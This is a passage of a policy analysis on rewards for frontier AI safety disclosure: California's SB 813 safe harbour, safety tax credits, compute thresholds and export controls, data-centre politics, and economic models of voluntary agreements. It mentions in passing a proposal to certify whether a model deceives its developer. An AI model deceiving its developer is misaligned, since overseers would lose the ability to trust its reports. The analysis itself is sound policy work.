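Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice get a more tangible reward, because they know in advance what the AI Office will accept as compliance with the AI Act. A company that later withdraws must still obey the Act, but it has to convince the AI Office that its own methods are good enough, and it may face the same extra requests for information as Meta.

Companies can sign only some chapters of the Code. In July 2025, xAI announced that it would sign the chapter on safety and security, but not those on transparency and copyright.

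This reward costs taxpayers very little, but its value depends on the binding law behind it. Legal certainty is valuable to a company that could otherwise be fined 3% of its worldwide turnover. California would struggle to offer the same incentive, because few large developers would change their plans to avoid a $1 million fine.

### Protection from lawsuits

Californians can normally sue a company whose carelessness injures them. A safe harbour would remove some of this legal risk for companies, and California came fairly close to creating one.

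Under the original version of Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, the attorney general would have authorized private bodies to certify AI models. Each body would have needed a plan for getting developers to disclose risks and incidents to it. In return, developers of certified models would have had a defence against all claims for injury or property damage except those for intentional misconduct, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

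Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of losing a $2 billion negligence case. Its expected loss is $20 million a year, so complete protection from liability is worth about that much to a company that cares only about the average cost. It might disclose a great deal to a certifier in exchange for that protection. But the expected loss was also its financial reason to prevent the accident. Once it had the certificate, it would have little reason to do more than the certifier required.

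The Judiciary Committee illustrated this criticism with a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family couldn't recover damages from either the company or the software developer. The committee also warned that rewarding disclosure this way would give companies a reason not to look for dangers in their products, because what they found could help prove that they had caused harm intentionally.

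Legislators weakened the protection as the bill progressed:

| Version of SB 813 | What it offers a certified or audited developer in court |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | A defence against all but intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | A presumption that it took reasonable care, which the injured person can challenge |
| January 2026 | No protection in the official summary of the bill's provisions |
| As signed, September 2026 | The audit is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case |

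The May version of the bill appears in the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), and the January version in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). By January, the industry group TechNet complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives". It had also opposed the earlier version, which contained a very large incentive, because it objected to creating new certification bodies and thought they might neglect industry's views.

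The final text of California's SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". Developers don't have to hire these auditors. Those that do may pay market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The state must also publish a statement that it isn't endorsing anyone's AI.

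The final reward may be worth almost nothing. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people bringing lawsuits, had pointed out that courts can already consider whether a company followed good safety standards. The public doesn't get much either, because the law doesn't require the auditors to publish what they found at any particular developer, although they must send the state an annual report about their own methods, funding and independence.

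SB 813 could still be useful if it creates a supply of competent auditors, since Illinois will require annual audits from 2028 and the Accord's signatories need auditors now. BSA, a software industry group, objected that designating auditors could favor particular methods before anyone knows which work best.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a narrower bargain, in which developers could choose to have a private body check whether they meet a heightened standard of care. The government would authorize and oversee this body. In exchange, developers would be protected from liability when customers misuse their models. If a criminal used a certified model to commit fraud, for example, the victim couldn't sue the developer for negligence, but consumer protection and civil rights laws would still apply. Ball wants several private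 bodies to compete because he doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough. He also thinks an intermediary could help companies share safety information without breaking antitrust law, which would address one of the Accord's problems.

Competition between certifiers has an obvious danger. Developers choose and pay them, so the most lenient certifier may attract the most business. The Judiciary Committee raised this concern about SB 813, while Ball says his proposal includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom. (Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the organization that sponsored SB 813 and hoped to become a certifier under it, though he writes that his views are his own.)

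A safe harbour encourages a company to cooperate by weakening the threat of lawsuits, so it is likely to make the company respond less to public anger about accidents, a drawback that cash rewards don't have.

### Money, contracts and insurance

Arbel's *Catalytic Regulation* (2026) makes the fullest case for paying developers to be safer. His main proposal, which he developed with the tax expert Mirit Eyal, is a tax credit that would let a company subtract a share of its spending on safety research from its tax bill.

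Leading developers aren't short of money, but Arbel thinks a tax credit would change how they spend it. He writes that OpenAI publicly promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, then gave the team only 1% to 2%. A research director deciding which team gets the next cluster of chips might choose differently if the credit made safety work less expensive. Arbel models the credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave companies a tax credit for developing treatments for rare diseases. Hundreds of new drugs followed, but the Act also gave companies seven years of exclusive sales, so the credit was probably only part of the reason.

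Arbel would also reward customers. A business might get a 10% tax credit for using an AI service that had passed a safety certification. Foreign developers would want to qualify to sell to Americans, much as foreign manufacturers redesigned their appliances to meet American energy standards. This is a clever way to reach companies outside a government's jurisdiction, but it requires a reliable certificate. Among other things, Arbel would like the certificate to cover whether a model is deceiving its developer, which inspectors can't yet measure as confidently as they can measure a refrigerator's electricity use.

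Governments could also favor safer developers when they buy AI. Arbel suggests a charter whose members would get priority for federal contracts and faster security clearances. The California legislature passed a stricter measure, SB 892, in 2024, which would have stopped state agencies from buying automated decision systems until the state adopted a purchasing standard. Governor Newsom vetoed it, partly because he expected delays and higher costs. His veto shows a general difficulty with using procurement to promote safety, since the agency buying the software may care more about price and speed.

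Insurers could reward disclosure without a government programme. An insurer that covered a developer against lawsuits would want to see its test results and incident records, and could charge less if they were good. With its own money at stake, it would have more reason to read them carefully than a certifier that gets paid either way. But the appeal of the discount depends on the developer expecting to pay for the harm it causes, so a safe harbour would make insurance less valuable. Insurance also does little about the largest disasters. If an accident caused $100 billion of damage, a developer worth $20 billion couldn't pay for most of it, so it would have little financial reason to insure against the damage beyond its worth.

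Prestige is the cheapest reward. Arbel proposes a presidential medal for AI safety and a public leaderboard, and points to an American workplace safety programme whose members have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. This comparison probably overstates the programme's effect, because workplaces have to meet its standards to join and many must already have been safer than average.

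Arbel also argues that American lawmakers, though reluctant to restrict companies that compete with China, may be willing to pay them. The money would help researchers discover which safety practices work, and courts and regulators could later turn those practices into requirements. He compares this to the three-point seat belt, which Volvo made standard in 1959, nine years before federal law required seat belts in new American cars. The example supports his claim that good practice can come before regulation, but it also suggests that relying on good practice has limits, since by his own account three-point belts took decades to become ubiquitous.

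He says that rewards "foreclose nothing", meaning that a government can still pass stricter laws afterwards. The government would still have the legal power to do so, but it may lack the political support if voters see the rewards and conclude that the problem is under control.

### What a 20% tax credit would buy

A subsidy can easily pay companies for what they would have done anyway. Suppose a developer spends $50 million a year on audits and evaluations, and the government gives it a 20% credit on the whole amount. The credit costs taxpayers $10 million, and the cost of each extra dollar of safety work is

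$10 million ÷ ($50 million − what the developer would have spent without the credit)

| Spending without the credit | Extra safety work | Cost to taxpayers per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $50 million | $0.20 |
| $25 million | $25 million | $0.40 |
| $40 million | $10 million | $1.00 |
| $45 million | $5 million | $2.00 |
| $49 million | $1 million | $10.00 |
| $50 million | None | No extra work at any price |

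If the developer would have spent $40 million anyway, taxpayers fund the entire increase, because the developer spends $50 million and gets $10 million back. If it would have spent $45 million, it ends up paying $5 million less than it would have, and taxpayers spend $10 million to get $5 million of extra work. That is expensive, but it could still be worthwhile if the extra work prevented something terrible.

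The lower rows look more realistic for work that developers already do or will soon have to do. A credit for the annual audits in Illinois would mostly reward companies for obeying the law. The credit would probably achieve more if it covered only neglected work. Security against insiders might qualify, though the White House study can't show which companies neglect it and which do it without disclosing it.

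The government could also pay only for spending above a baseline, as the existing American research credit roughly does. With a baseline of $40 million, the 20% credit would apply to the last $10 million and cost $2 million. If the baseline were accurate, taxpayers would pay 20 cents for each extra dollar of safety work. The developer would still save 20 cents on each additional dollar, so its incentive to spend more would be just as strong. But outsiders know little about developers' safety budgets, and a company that expected the credit might hold back its spending for a year to get a lower baseline.

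Companies might also relabel ordinary research as safety work. Arbel accepts that the two are hard to separate, because models often score better on safety tests as they become more capable. He replies that companies already have overwhelming reasons to invest in capabilities, so it would be irrational to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy and risk bad publicity. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that they would spend the subsidy on making models more powerful, but it is less convincing about relabelling, which doesn't require an elaborate scheme. An accountant could move existing projects into a different category, and outsiders would have trouble noticing. Arbel and Eyal propose audits to catch this, but audits would add to the cost.

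Even honest spending may produce little more than paperwork. A credit based on cost pays as much for a useless $5 million audit as for an excellent one. The government could pay for results instead, such as the number of serious flaws an auditor finds and the developer fixes, but developers might then prefer to find many easy flaws.

The cost to the treasury is a weaker objection, at least at this scale. If all six signatories of the Accord claimed the credit on $50 million of safety spending each, the credit would cost $60 million a year. Voters might still resent giving money to such rich companies, and the cost would grow with safety budgets.

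The public wouldn't learn anything from a credit alone, because companies' tax returns are confidential. The government could pay the credit only if the company published the audit, so that journalists and customers could react to it. It could also withdraw the credit from a company that broke its published safety plan. In this example the company would lose $10 million, ten times California's maximum fine for a single violation.

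## Rules and incentives for compute

Companies and tax officials could argue for years about what counts as safety work, but they would have less to dispute if the government counted chips instead. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, which run for months in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, so a government that wants to count, tax or restrict compute can focus on a few companies.

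Toner and Fist, who summarized a series of expert workshops in 2023, give further reasons to regulate compute. Compute is fairly simple to define, measure and verify, and more of it usually makes a given type of model more capable. A high threshold also spares small companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so a regulator wouldn't have much to monitor.

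### What 10^26 operations cost

The threshold in California and New York is easier to judge in dollars. Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip, can in theory perform about 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose each one manages 4 × 10^14. The threshold is then

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $139 million. Rents vary a lot, and the bill would be $69 million at $1 an hour and $278 million at $4. A cluster of 20,000 such chips would need about 145 days. The developer's total spending would be much higher, because these dollar figures leave out salaries, failed experiments and the cost of running the finished model for customers.

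### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

Compute measures effort better than it measures danger, because developers keep learning to do more with less. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly. They combined the results of 38 benchmarks (standard tests) to place 179 models on one scale of capability, and then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + q

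Here k is how much extra compute helps and q is the quality of the developer's methods. They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, q rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year. The estimate of k comes from only three families of models, and the plausible range for the yearly reduction in compute runs from none to a factor of 50.

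Other estimates vary just as widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) derives about 3 from the falling price of running models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the least compute anyone has used to match an existing capability, perhaps the most relevant measure for a regulator worried about imitators.

The table starts with a capability that takes 10^26 operations today. The last column assumes that compute per dollar also improves by a factor of 1.5 each year, the long-run rate in *From AGI to ASI* (2026).

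| Years from now | Compute needed, 3× a year | Compute needed, 6× a year | Compute needed, 60× a year | Cost, 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | $139 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 | $15 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | $1.7 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^20 | $190,000 |

At the middle rate, a developer could reach the same capability after one year without crossing California's threshold, and after two years without crossing Europe's lower one.

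The table may be too pessimistic about small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two innovations could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023, and that both help large training runs more than small ones. A university lab therefore wouldn't get the full factor of 6. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the gain comes from better data, and notes that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold.

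How well a compute threshold works depends on its purpose. The compute behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a fixed threshold will keep covering the leading developers. That is enough if the concern is unprecedented models. But if the concern is models that can help someone make a biological weapon, the tenth developer to reach that capability is dangerous too, and may use too little compute to cross the threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments would then have to keep lowering the threshold, so the rules would gradually stop sparing small companies, and that compute rules would hardly work at all if a dangerous model could one day be trained on a single consumer chip.

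Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses after training. A model can give better answers if it spends longer on each question or tries many times and picks the best attempt. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that uses more compute when it answers. The European threshold does not count this additional compute, and neither did the American federal one.

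A sharp threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Toner and Fist compare this to the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led people to split large transactions into smaller ones. Suppose a disclosure law applies above 10^26 operations, complying costs $5 million, and a developer has planned a run of 1.03 × 10^26. Trimming the run by 3% would save the developer the $5 million plus about $4 million in chip rent, and the model would be hardly any worse. Compute therefore works best as a way to decide which developers to examine more closely.

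### Reporting, licences and tracking

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and required owners of very large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California and New York later adopted the same threshold, but neither requires companies to publish how much compute they use.

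The main federal rules on compute now concern who can buy chips. An American company needs a licence from the Commerce Department to sell advanced AI chips to China. In December 2025 the government agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), by 11 May 2026 it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, including 150,000 for Tencent. If those chips performed like the one in the example above, together they could complete a run of 10^26 operations in just over three days. But none had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since stopped deliveries.

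Export licensing is a strong tool because a company that is refused a licence can't overcome the refusal by paying more. But the decision depends on who the buyer is and where the chips will go, so a Chinese developer can't improve its chances by publishing a safety framework.

Congress is close to tightening these controls. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. The bills weren't yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

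- The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to have location tracking or some other check against smuggling.
- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on the most advanced chips.
- The Match Act would restrict sales of the machines that make chips.

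The Chip Security Act is the closest thing to a national count of compute, but it covers only exports and may be weaker than it sounds. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and allowed "periodic" inspections instead of electronic tracking. Rehman, who isn't a lawyer, points out that a company that knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence before they arrive.

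The pressure that helped these bills advance was about China. Nvidia had lobbied successfully against a similar measure in 2025. In late October 2026, a scandal broke over its chief executive's relationship with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, and lawmakers of both parties turned against the company. Nvidia and others in the industry had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but by the start of December Nvidia was telling some foreign customers to install software that tracks chips.

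### Cheaper chips, tax breaks and faster permits

Governments also help companies get compute. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal pilot that began in 2024, gives researchers and teachers time on government machines and machines donated by companies. CalCompute, a cluster California has not yet built, has a similar purpose. Neither is likely to sway a frontier developer, which already has far more computing power than a public programme could offer. They might affect developers indirectly, because university researchers with enough compute can test companies' claims and give journalists independent evidence to report.

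A cash subsidy would need to be large to matter. If a government covered five per cent of the $139 million training bill only for companies with a published safety plan, the subsidy would be $6.9 million, about seven times California's maximum fine for one violation. But a developer with $10 billion in annual sales takes in that much in about six hours, and might turn the subsidy down if disclosure could lose it one big customer.

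A subsidy on all of the company's compute would give it a stronger incentive. If the company spent $5 billion a year on compute, a 5% subsidy would be worth $250 million. But the government would be making frontier training cheaper in order to make it safer, and a company that kept its budget the same could buy about 5% more compute. The tax credit for safety research in the previous section doesn't have this problem.

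Many states already exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. Virginia has kept its exemption but in July 2026 began taxing data centres' electricity at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to PulseAugur's *Virginia enacts first-ever data center electricity tax, projecting $600M annually*, an automated news summary. The electricity tax is close to a tax on compute, but it is small. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the run of 10^26 operations uses 97 million kilowatt-hours and the tax comes to $1.1 million, less than 1% of the training bill.

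The federal government lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment from their taxable income at once, a rule called bonus depreciation. At the 21% corporate tax rate, a company that buys $1 billion of equipment saves $210 million in tax immediately. If it had to spread the deduction over five equal yearly instalments starting now, it would save $42 million a year, worth about $181 million today at an 8% interest rate. The tax break is therefore worth about $29 million, or about 3% of the equipment's price.

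In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner of Virginia proposed the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would deny AI data centres bonus depreciation unless they earned Gold or Platinum, the top two grades in LEED, a rating system for green buildings. The Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency could accept an equivalent standard.

The same bill would require anyone running a data centre that needs 25 megawatts or more to report its water and electricity use and its backup generators every year, and the government would publish the reports. Knowingly failing to report could cost up to $100,000 a day, a hundred times what New York charges a frontier developer that doesn't register.

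The bill doesn't require any information about AI models. *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (Curi, 2026) reports that Warner put mandatory government testing of advanced models into a separate bill, the Secure AI Development Act. Outsiders might still learn something about compute from the electricity figures. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 25 megawatts powers about 18,000 chips, enough to finish a training run of 10^26 operations in around 160 days. An analyst could use the reports to list the sites where such a run is possible, but couldn't tell whether a site was being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

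The Tax Foundation, a research group that generally favors full deductions for investment, argues that Warner's bill would complicate the tax code, draw arbitrary lines between companies and perhaps push investment abroad.

Faster permits may be the best bargain for a government. Opening a cluster of 20,000 chips one month sooner would give a developer extra chip time worth about $29 million at $2 per chip-hour, four times the 5% subsidy, while the state would mostly pay for some extra staff. Pennsylvania already links faster approval to compliance with its electricity grid rules, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. In Congress, a bill to change federal permitting and protect households from data centres' energy costs cleared a Senate vote by 73 to 25 on 9 November but still needed amendments and a final vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects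 For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

None of these benefits appears to depend on AI safety disclosure, and neither Warner's tax bill nor the permitting bill would change that. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* does propose such a link, with governments letting companies buy the newest chips only if they join a safety scheme. Joining should appeal to developers because those chips are scarce. Since a developer could make little progress without them, this would work much more like a licence than a reward.

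Such a condition would also have to specify whom it binds. Developers often rent their data centres, so the company that gets the tax break or permit may never have trained a model. That company would need to include the condition in the developer's lease.

### A cap or a tax

A government could limit compute by capping the total or taxing each unit. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which is better for regulation in general. He wasn't writing about AI, so applying his result to compute is an inference.

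If the government knew everything, it could get the same outcome either way. But it doesn't know exactly how much developers would gain from more compute. Under a tax, they will use more than the government expected if compute turns out to be unusually valuable. Under a cap, the total stays where the government put it, even if another unit would have done a lot of good. Weitzman's formula, rearranged for a harmful activity, is

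average advantage of a tax over a cap = σ² × (v − h) ÷ (2v²)

Here σ² is the variance of the government's error about the value of an extra unit of compute. As developers use more compute, that value falls at rate v and the harm from an extra unit rises at rate h. A positive result favors the tax, and a negative one favors the cap.

For example, suppose σ² = 100 and v = 2, with compute measured in units of 10^26 operations and value in millions of dollars. If harm rises slowly, with h = 1, the tax is better by 100 × (2 − 1) ÷ 8 = $12.5 million. If harm rises steeply, with h = 6, the cap is better by $50 million. The typical error under the tax is five units of compute in either direction, and when harm rises steeply, using five units too many adds much more harm than using five too few avoids.

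Someone who thinks the danger from AI rises steeply with compute has a reason to prefer a cap. This argument is weaker if nobody knows where the steep rise begins. Suppose disaster becomes certain once compute passes some threshold, which is equally likely to be anywhere in a wide range. Each extra unit of compute within that range then adds the same expected harm, so h is zero and the formula favors a tax, even though the actual danger jumps at a single point.

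A breakthrough that makes compute more profitable could also make it more dangerous, and under a tax, developers would then expand just as the danger rose. This favors a cap, but the simple formula leaves it out because it assumes that surprises about value and harm are unrelated. On balance, a cap looks better for someone who fears sudden breakthroughs, though the case is less clear than the phrase "steeply rising harm" suggests. Either instrument would also need frequent revision. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a fixed cap would permit six times as much effective compute after one year.

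The choice between a tradable cap and a tax also affects what public pressure can achieve. Suppose the government caps total compute and lets developers trade their shares. If campaigners persuade one developer to train a smaller model, it can sell its unused share to a rival, and the total doesn't change. Under a tax, training the smaller model reduces the total unless rivals independently decide to use more. In the first section's terms, d is strongly negative for efforts to reduce compute under a tradable cap.

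### What people dislike about data centres

Public pressure over compute was intense in 2026. Opponents of data centres won nearly all of November's local ballot contests over them, and FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consultancy that counted 44 successful restrictions. Citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). National Law Review reports that the measures most often limited a site's power, typically to 25 megawatts.

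Texas went further in August, when Governor Greg Abbott stopped new data centres from connecting to the state's main grid until regulators had audited them. Companies, mostly data-centre developers, had asked for 474 gigawatts of power, more than five times the state's record demand. The audit covers each project's financing, electricity, water, noise and ownership, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026). Projects that don't meet the audit's transparency requirements can't connect, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026), although sites that generate all their own power may be exempt.

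Making a data centre's electricity supply conditional on disclosure is a far stronger way to make companies disclose information than a $1 million fine, because a data centre can't run without power. But Texas doesn't require companies to disclose what the models inside can do.

People who oppose data centres mostly cite resource use and local effects. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of Americans opposed having one built locally, compared with 53% for a nuclear power plant. Asked why, half of the opponents mentioned the resources that data centres use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About a fifth mentioned the local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining reasons were worries about AI itself.

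Crowell & Moring cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two, so the poll doesn't show how many voters were angry about electricity bills and how many were afraid of a rogue model.

Public pressure hasn't yet slowed developers much. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts into service by 2027. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for small sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, some of which would fit under the limits that voters have just passed. National Law Review notes that the restrictions make existing data centres more valuable, because their owners face less new competition. Developers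 that already have plenty of compute might therefore gain from the backlash.

This kind of opposition gives a company good reasons to recycle its water, pay for its own power lines and build farther from houses. It gives the company little reason to test its models more carefully, because the neighbours would have the same complaints if the models were perfectly safe. In November Abbott lost his seat to Gina Hinojosa, who has called for an immediate moratorium on data centres. A moratorium would stop careful and reckless developers alike, and publishing a better safety plan would not exempt them.

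## Why firms act before a law requires it

The prospect of a law can change what a company does years before any law takes effect. A developer that expects lawmakers to require expensive safety tests may offer to do cheaper ones now, hoping lawmakers will then decide not to regulate it. Economists have modelled this bargain since the 1990s, mostly for polluting factories.

### What a firm will pay to avoid a law

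The basic model comes from Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. A government offers not to pursue a law if a firm makes some agreed improvement. If the firm refuses, the government tries to pass the law and may fail. A firm that cares only about its average costs accepts the deal when

cost of the voluntary action ≤ chance of the law × cost of obeying the law

If a law would cost a firm $100 million to obey and has a 30% chance of passing, the firm will spend up to $30 million on voluntary measures to avoid it. A $20 million subsidy for firms that take these measures raises the limit to $50 million. If public pressure doubles the law's chance of passing to 60%, the limit without a subsidy rises to $60 million.

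| | Limit at a 30% chance | Limit at a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | $30 million | $60 million |
| $20 million, only for firms that volunteer | $50 million | $80 million |
| $20 million, with or without a law | $44 million | $68 million |

The last row describes a subsidy like Arbel's tax credit, if companies could still claim it after a law passed. The law would then cost the firm only $80 million, so the firm has less reason to avoid it. Extra pressure adds $30 million to the limit in the first two rows but only $24 million in the last. In the notation of the first section, d is zero for a subsidy that ends when the law passes and slightly negative for one that continues.

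The model covers only what a firm does beyond its ordinary commercial interest, so it leaves out disclosures that double as advertising.

The limit is also lower if the government can't keep its side of the deal. A president can't promise that California or a future Congress won't pass a law. If volunteering only cuts the chance of a law from 30% to 10%, the firm saves an expected $20 million and will pay no more than that to volunteer.

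A firm also has less reason to act early if the law it expects is weak. Suppose that if the firm broke the law, it would have a 50% chance of being caught, which would bring a $1 million fine and $20 million of damage to its reputation. Breaking the law would cost it $10.5 million on average, so a 30% chance that the law passes would justify only about $3 million of voluntary effort.

### Where the agreement falls

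Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, work out the range of deals that a firm and a government would both accept. The firm rejects any deal that costs more than it expects to lose by refusing, and the government rejects any deal that does less good than it expects from trying to pass the law. Within that range, the firm might pay much less than its limit.

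In an invented example, the firm's safety effort, q, runs from 0 to 100, where 100 is what the law would require. Effort costs the firm q² ÷ 100, in millions of dollars, so full effort costs $100 million. Society's gain, net of that cost, is 4q − q² ÷ 50, so the law would be worth $200 million. If the government has a 30% chance of passing the law, it expects a gain of $60 million, and a voluntary effort of only 16 would be worth about the same.

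| Chance of the law | Least the government accepts | Most the firm accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Effort of 16, costing $2.7 million | Effort of 55, costing $30 million |
| 60% | Effort of 37, costing $13.5 million | Effort of 77, costing $60 million |

Bargaining power decides where the agreement falls between these limits. A firm that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer will propose an effort of 16, while a government in the same position will demand 55. An official who badly wants a signed agreement before an election will struggle to hold out for 55. More public pressure raises both limits, but a government with little bargaining power may still get less when the chance of a law is 60% than one with a lot of bargaining power would get when the chance is 30%.

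In this example, the government would accept an effort of 16 over a 30% chance of 100, which averages 30, because the first safety measures do the most good per unit of effort and the government gets them for certain. The example leaves out the staff and political effort needed to pass a law. Including them would lower the government's minimum further.

In their 1997 working paper, Segerson and Miceli show that with a single firm, there is always some voluntary agreement that both the firm and the regulator prefer to the risk of a law. A more likely law generally leads to more effort by the firm. If a law is likely enough, that effort can reach the level that is best for society, though it may not. With several firms, free-riding can prevent an agreement. Manzini (2000) finds in *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* that the toughest firm essentially determines the outcome.

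A firm can also improve its bargaining position by acting before negotiations begin. Suppose it makes an effort of 20 at a cost of $4 million. Society gets $72 million of the law's possible $200 million benefit, so the government has less reason to pursue the rest. If the chance of a law falls in proportion to the benefit still available, it drops from 30% to about 19%. The highest total cost the firm would accept in a negotiation, including the $4 million already spent, then falls from $30 million to about $22 million.

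Fleckinger and Glachant find that such early action makes society worse off if a negotiated agreement follows, because it weakens the threat behind the agreement. It makes society better off if the government can only legislate. Both results require that the government can affect the chance of a law. If it can affect only how strict the law is, early action leaves society neither better nor worse off. These findings therefore don't show that developers' early safety frameworks were harmful, though a modest framework published at the right time could plausibly make a stricter bill seem less urgent.

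### Once the law is in force

Campaigners can't make a law more likely when it already exists. Fleckinger and Glachant point out that legislating first removes the firm's incentive to sign an agreement. In the example above, a campaign that doubled the chance of a law added $30 million to what the firm would spend. Once a law requires the firm to spend $100 million, the same campaign adds nothing through the threat of legislation. This is a reason to expect a negative d.

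Even when no bill is pending, public pressure can work through enforcement, because a law that costs $100 million to obey achieves little if nobody makes firms obey it. Campaigners can urge an attorney general to investigate, and employees can provide evidence. Firms also care about their reputations. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that protests can make it harder for a company to get permits, and that activism can raise labour costs by making good employees harder to hire and keep.

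A firm may also do more than the law requires in exchange for easier treatment from regulators. Innes and Sam (2008) describe Performance Track, a programme of the US Environmental Protection Agency that offered members less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water permits. They also cite research suggesting that regulators may take less enforcement action against a firm that has invested in cheaper ways to cut pollution, which gives firms a reason to invest.

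Developers face a greater threat of further legislation after a disclosure law than after a law that sets a full safety standard. A developer that complies with SB 53 still has reason to worry about a second law that would require its safety plan to be adequate, and what it discloses under SB 53 may make that second law more likely.

### Doing just enough to prevent a campaign

Citizens who want a law have to find each other, learn about the problem and pay for lobbying. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) show that firms can take advantage of these difficulties.

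The model is a three-stage game. Firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then see what the firms have done and decide whether to organize, and if they do, both sides lobby over how strict the law will be. Finally, the firms produce and sell their goods.

Firms' voluntary effort can be greatest when campaigning for a law is moderately expensive, and can collapse when campaigning becomes very cheap. Suppose a successful campaign would bring citizens benefits worth $50 million and cost them $30 million in organizing and lobbying. If firms voluntarily provide just over $20 million of those benefits, the campaign is no longer worth running. If the campaign would cost $50 million or more, firms don't have to do anything. If it would cost only $5 million, firms would have to provide just over $45 million of benefits to prevent it, and they might prefer to do nothing and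 fight the law.

Maxwell and colleagues find that, under certain conditions, both firms and citizens end up better off when firms forestall a law this way than if they had fought over it, partly because neither has to pay for lobbying. But lobbying already produces a weaker law than would be best for society, and voluntary action may leave pollution even further from the ideal level. The result also assumes that citizens correctly judge what the firms have done. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which modest voluntary programmes reduced the demand for stricter rules.

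The model also assumes that firms can't undo their voluntary improvements, such as a factory's cleaner machinery. A safety policy is much easier to undo. Anthropic only had to edit a document to drop its promise to pause development, and a developer could do the same once a campaign had disbanded.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory on American factories in their 1998 working paper. Releases of 17 toxic chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation required the cuts. The researchers used membership in two conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation in each state. States with more members per person had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped, after controlling for income, population and several other differences.

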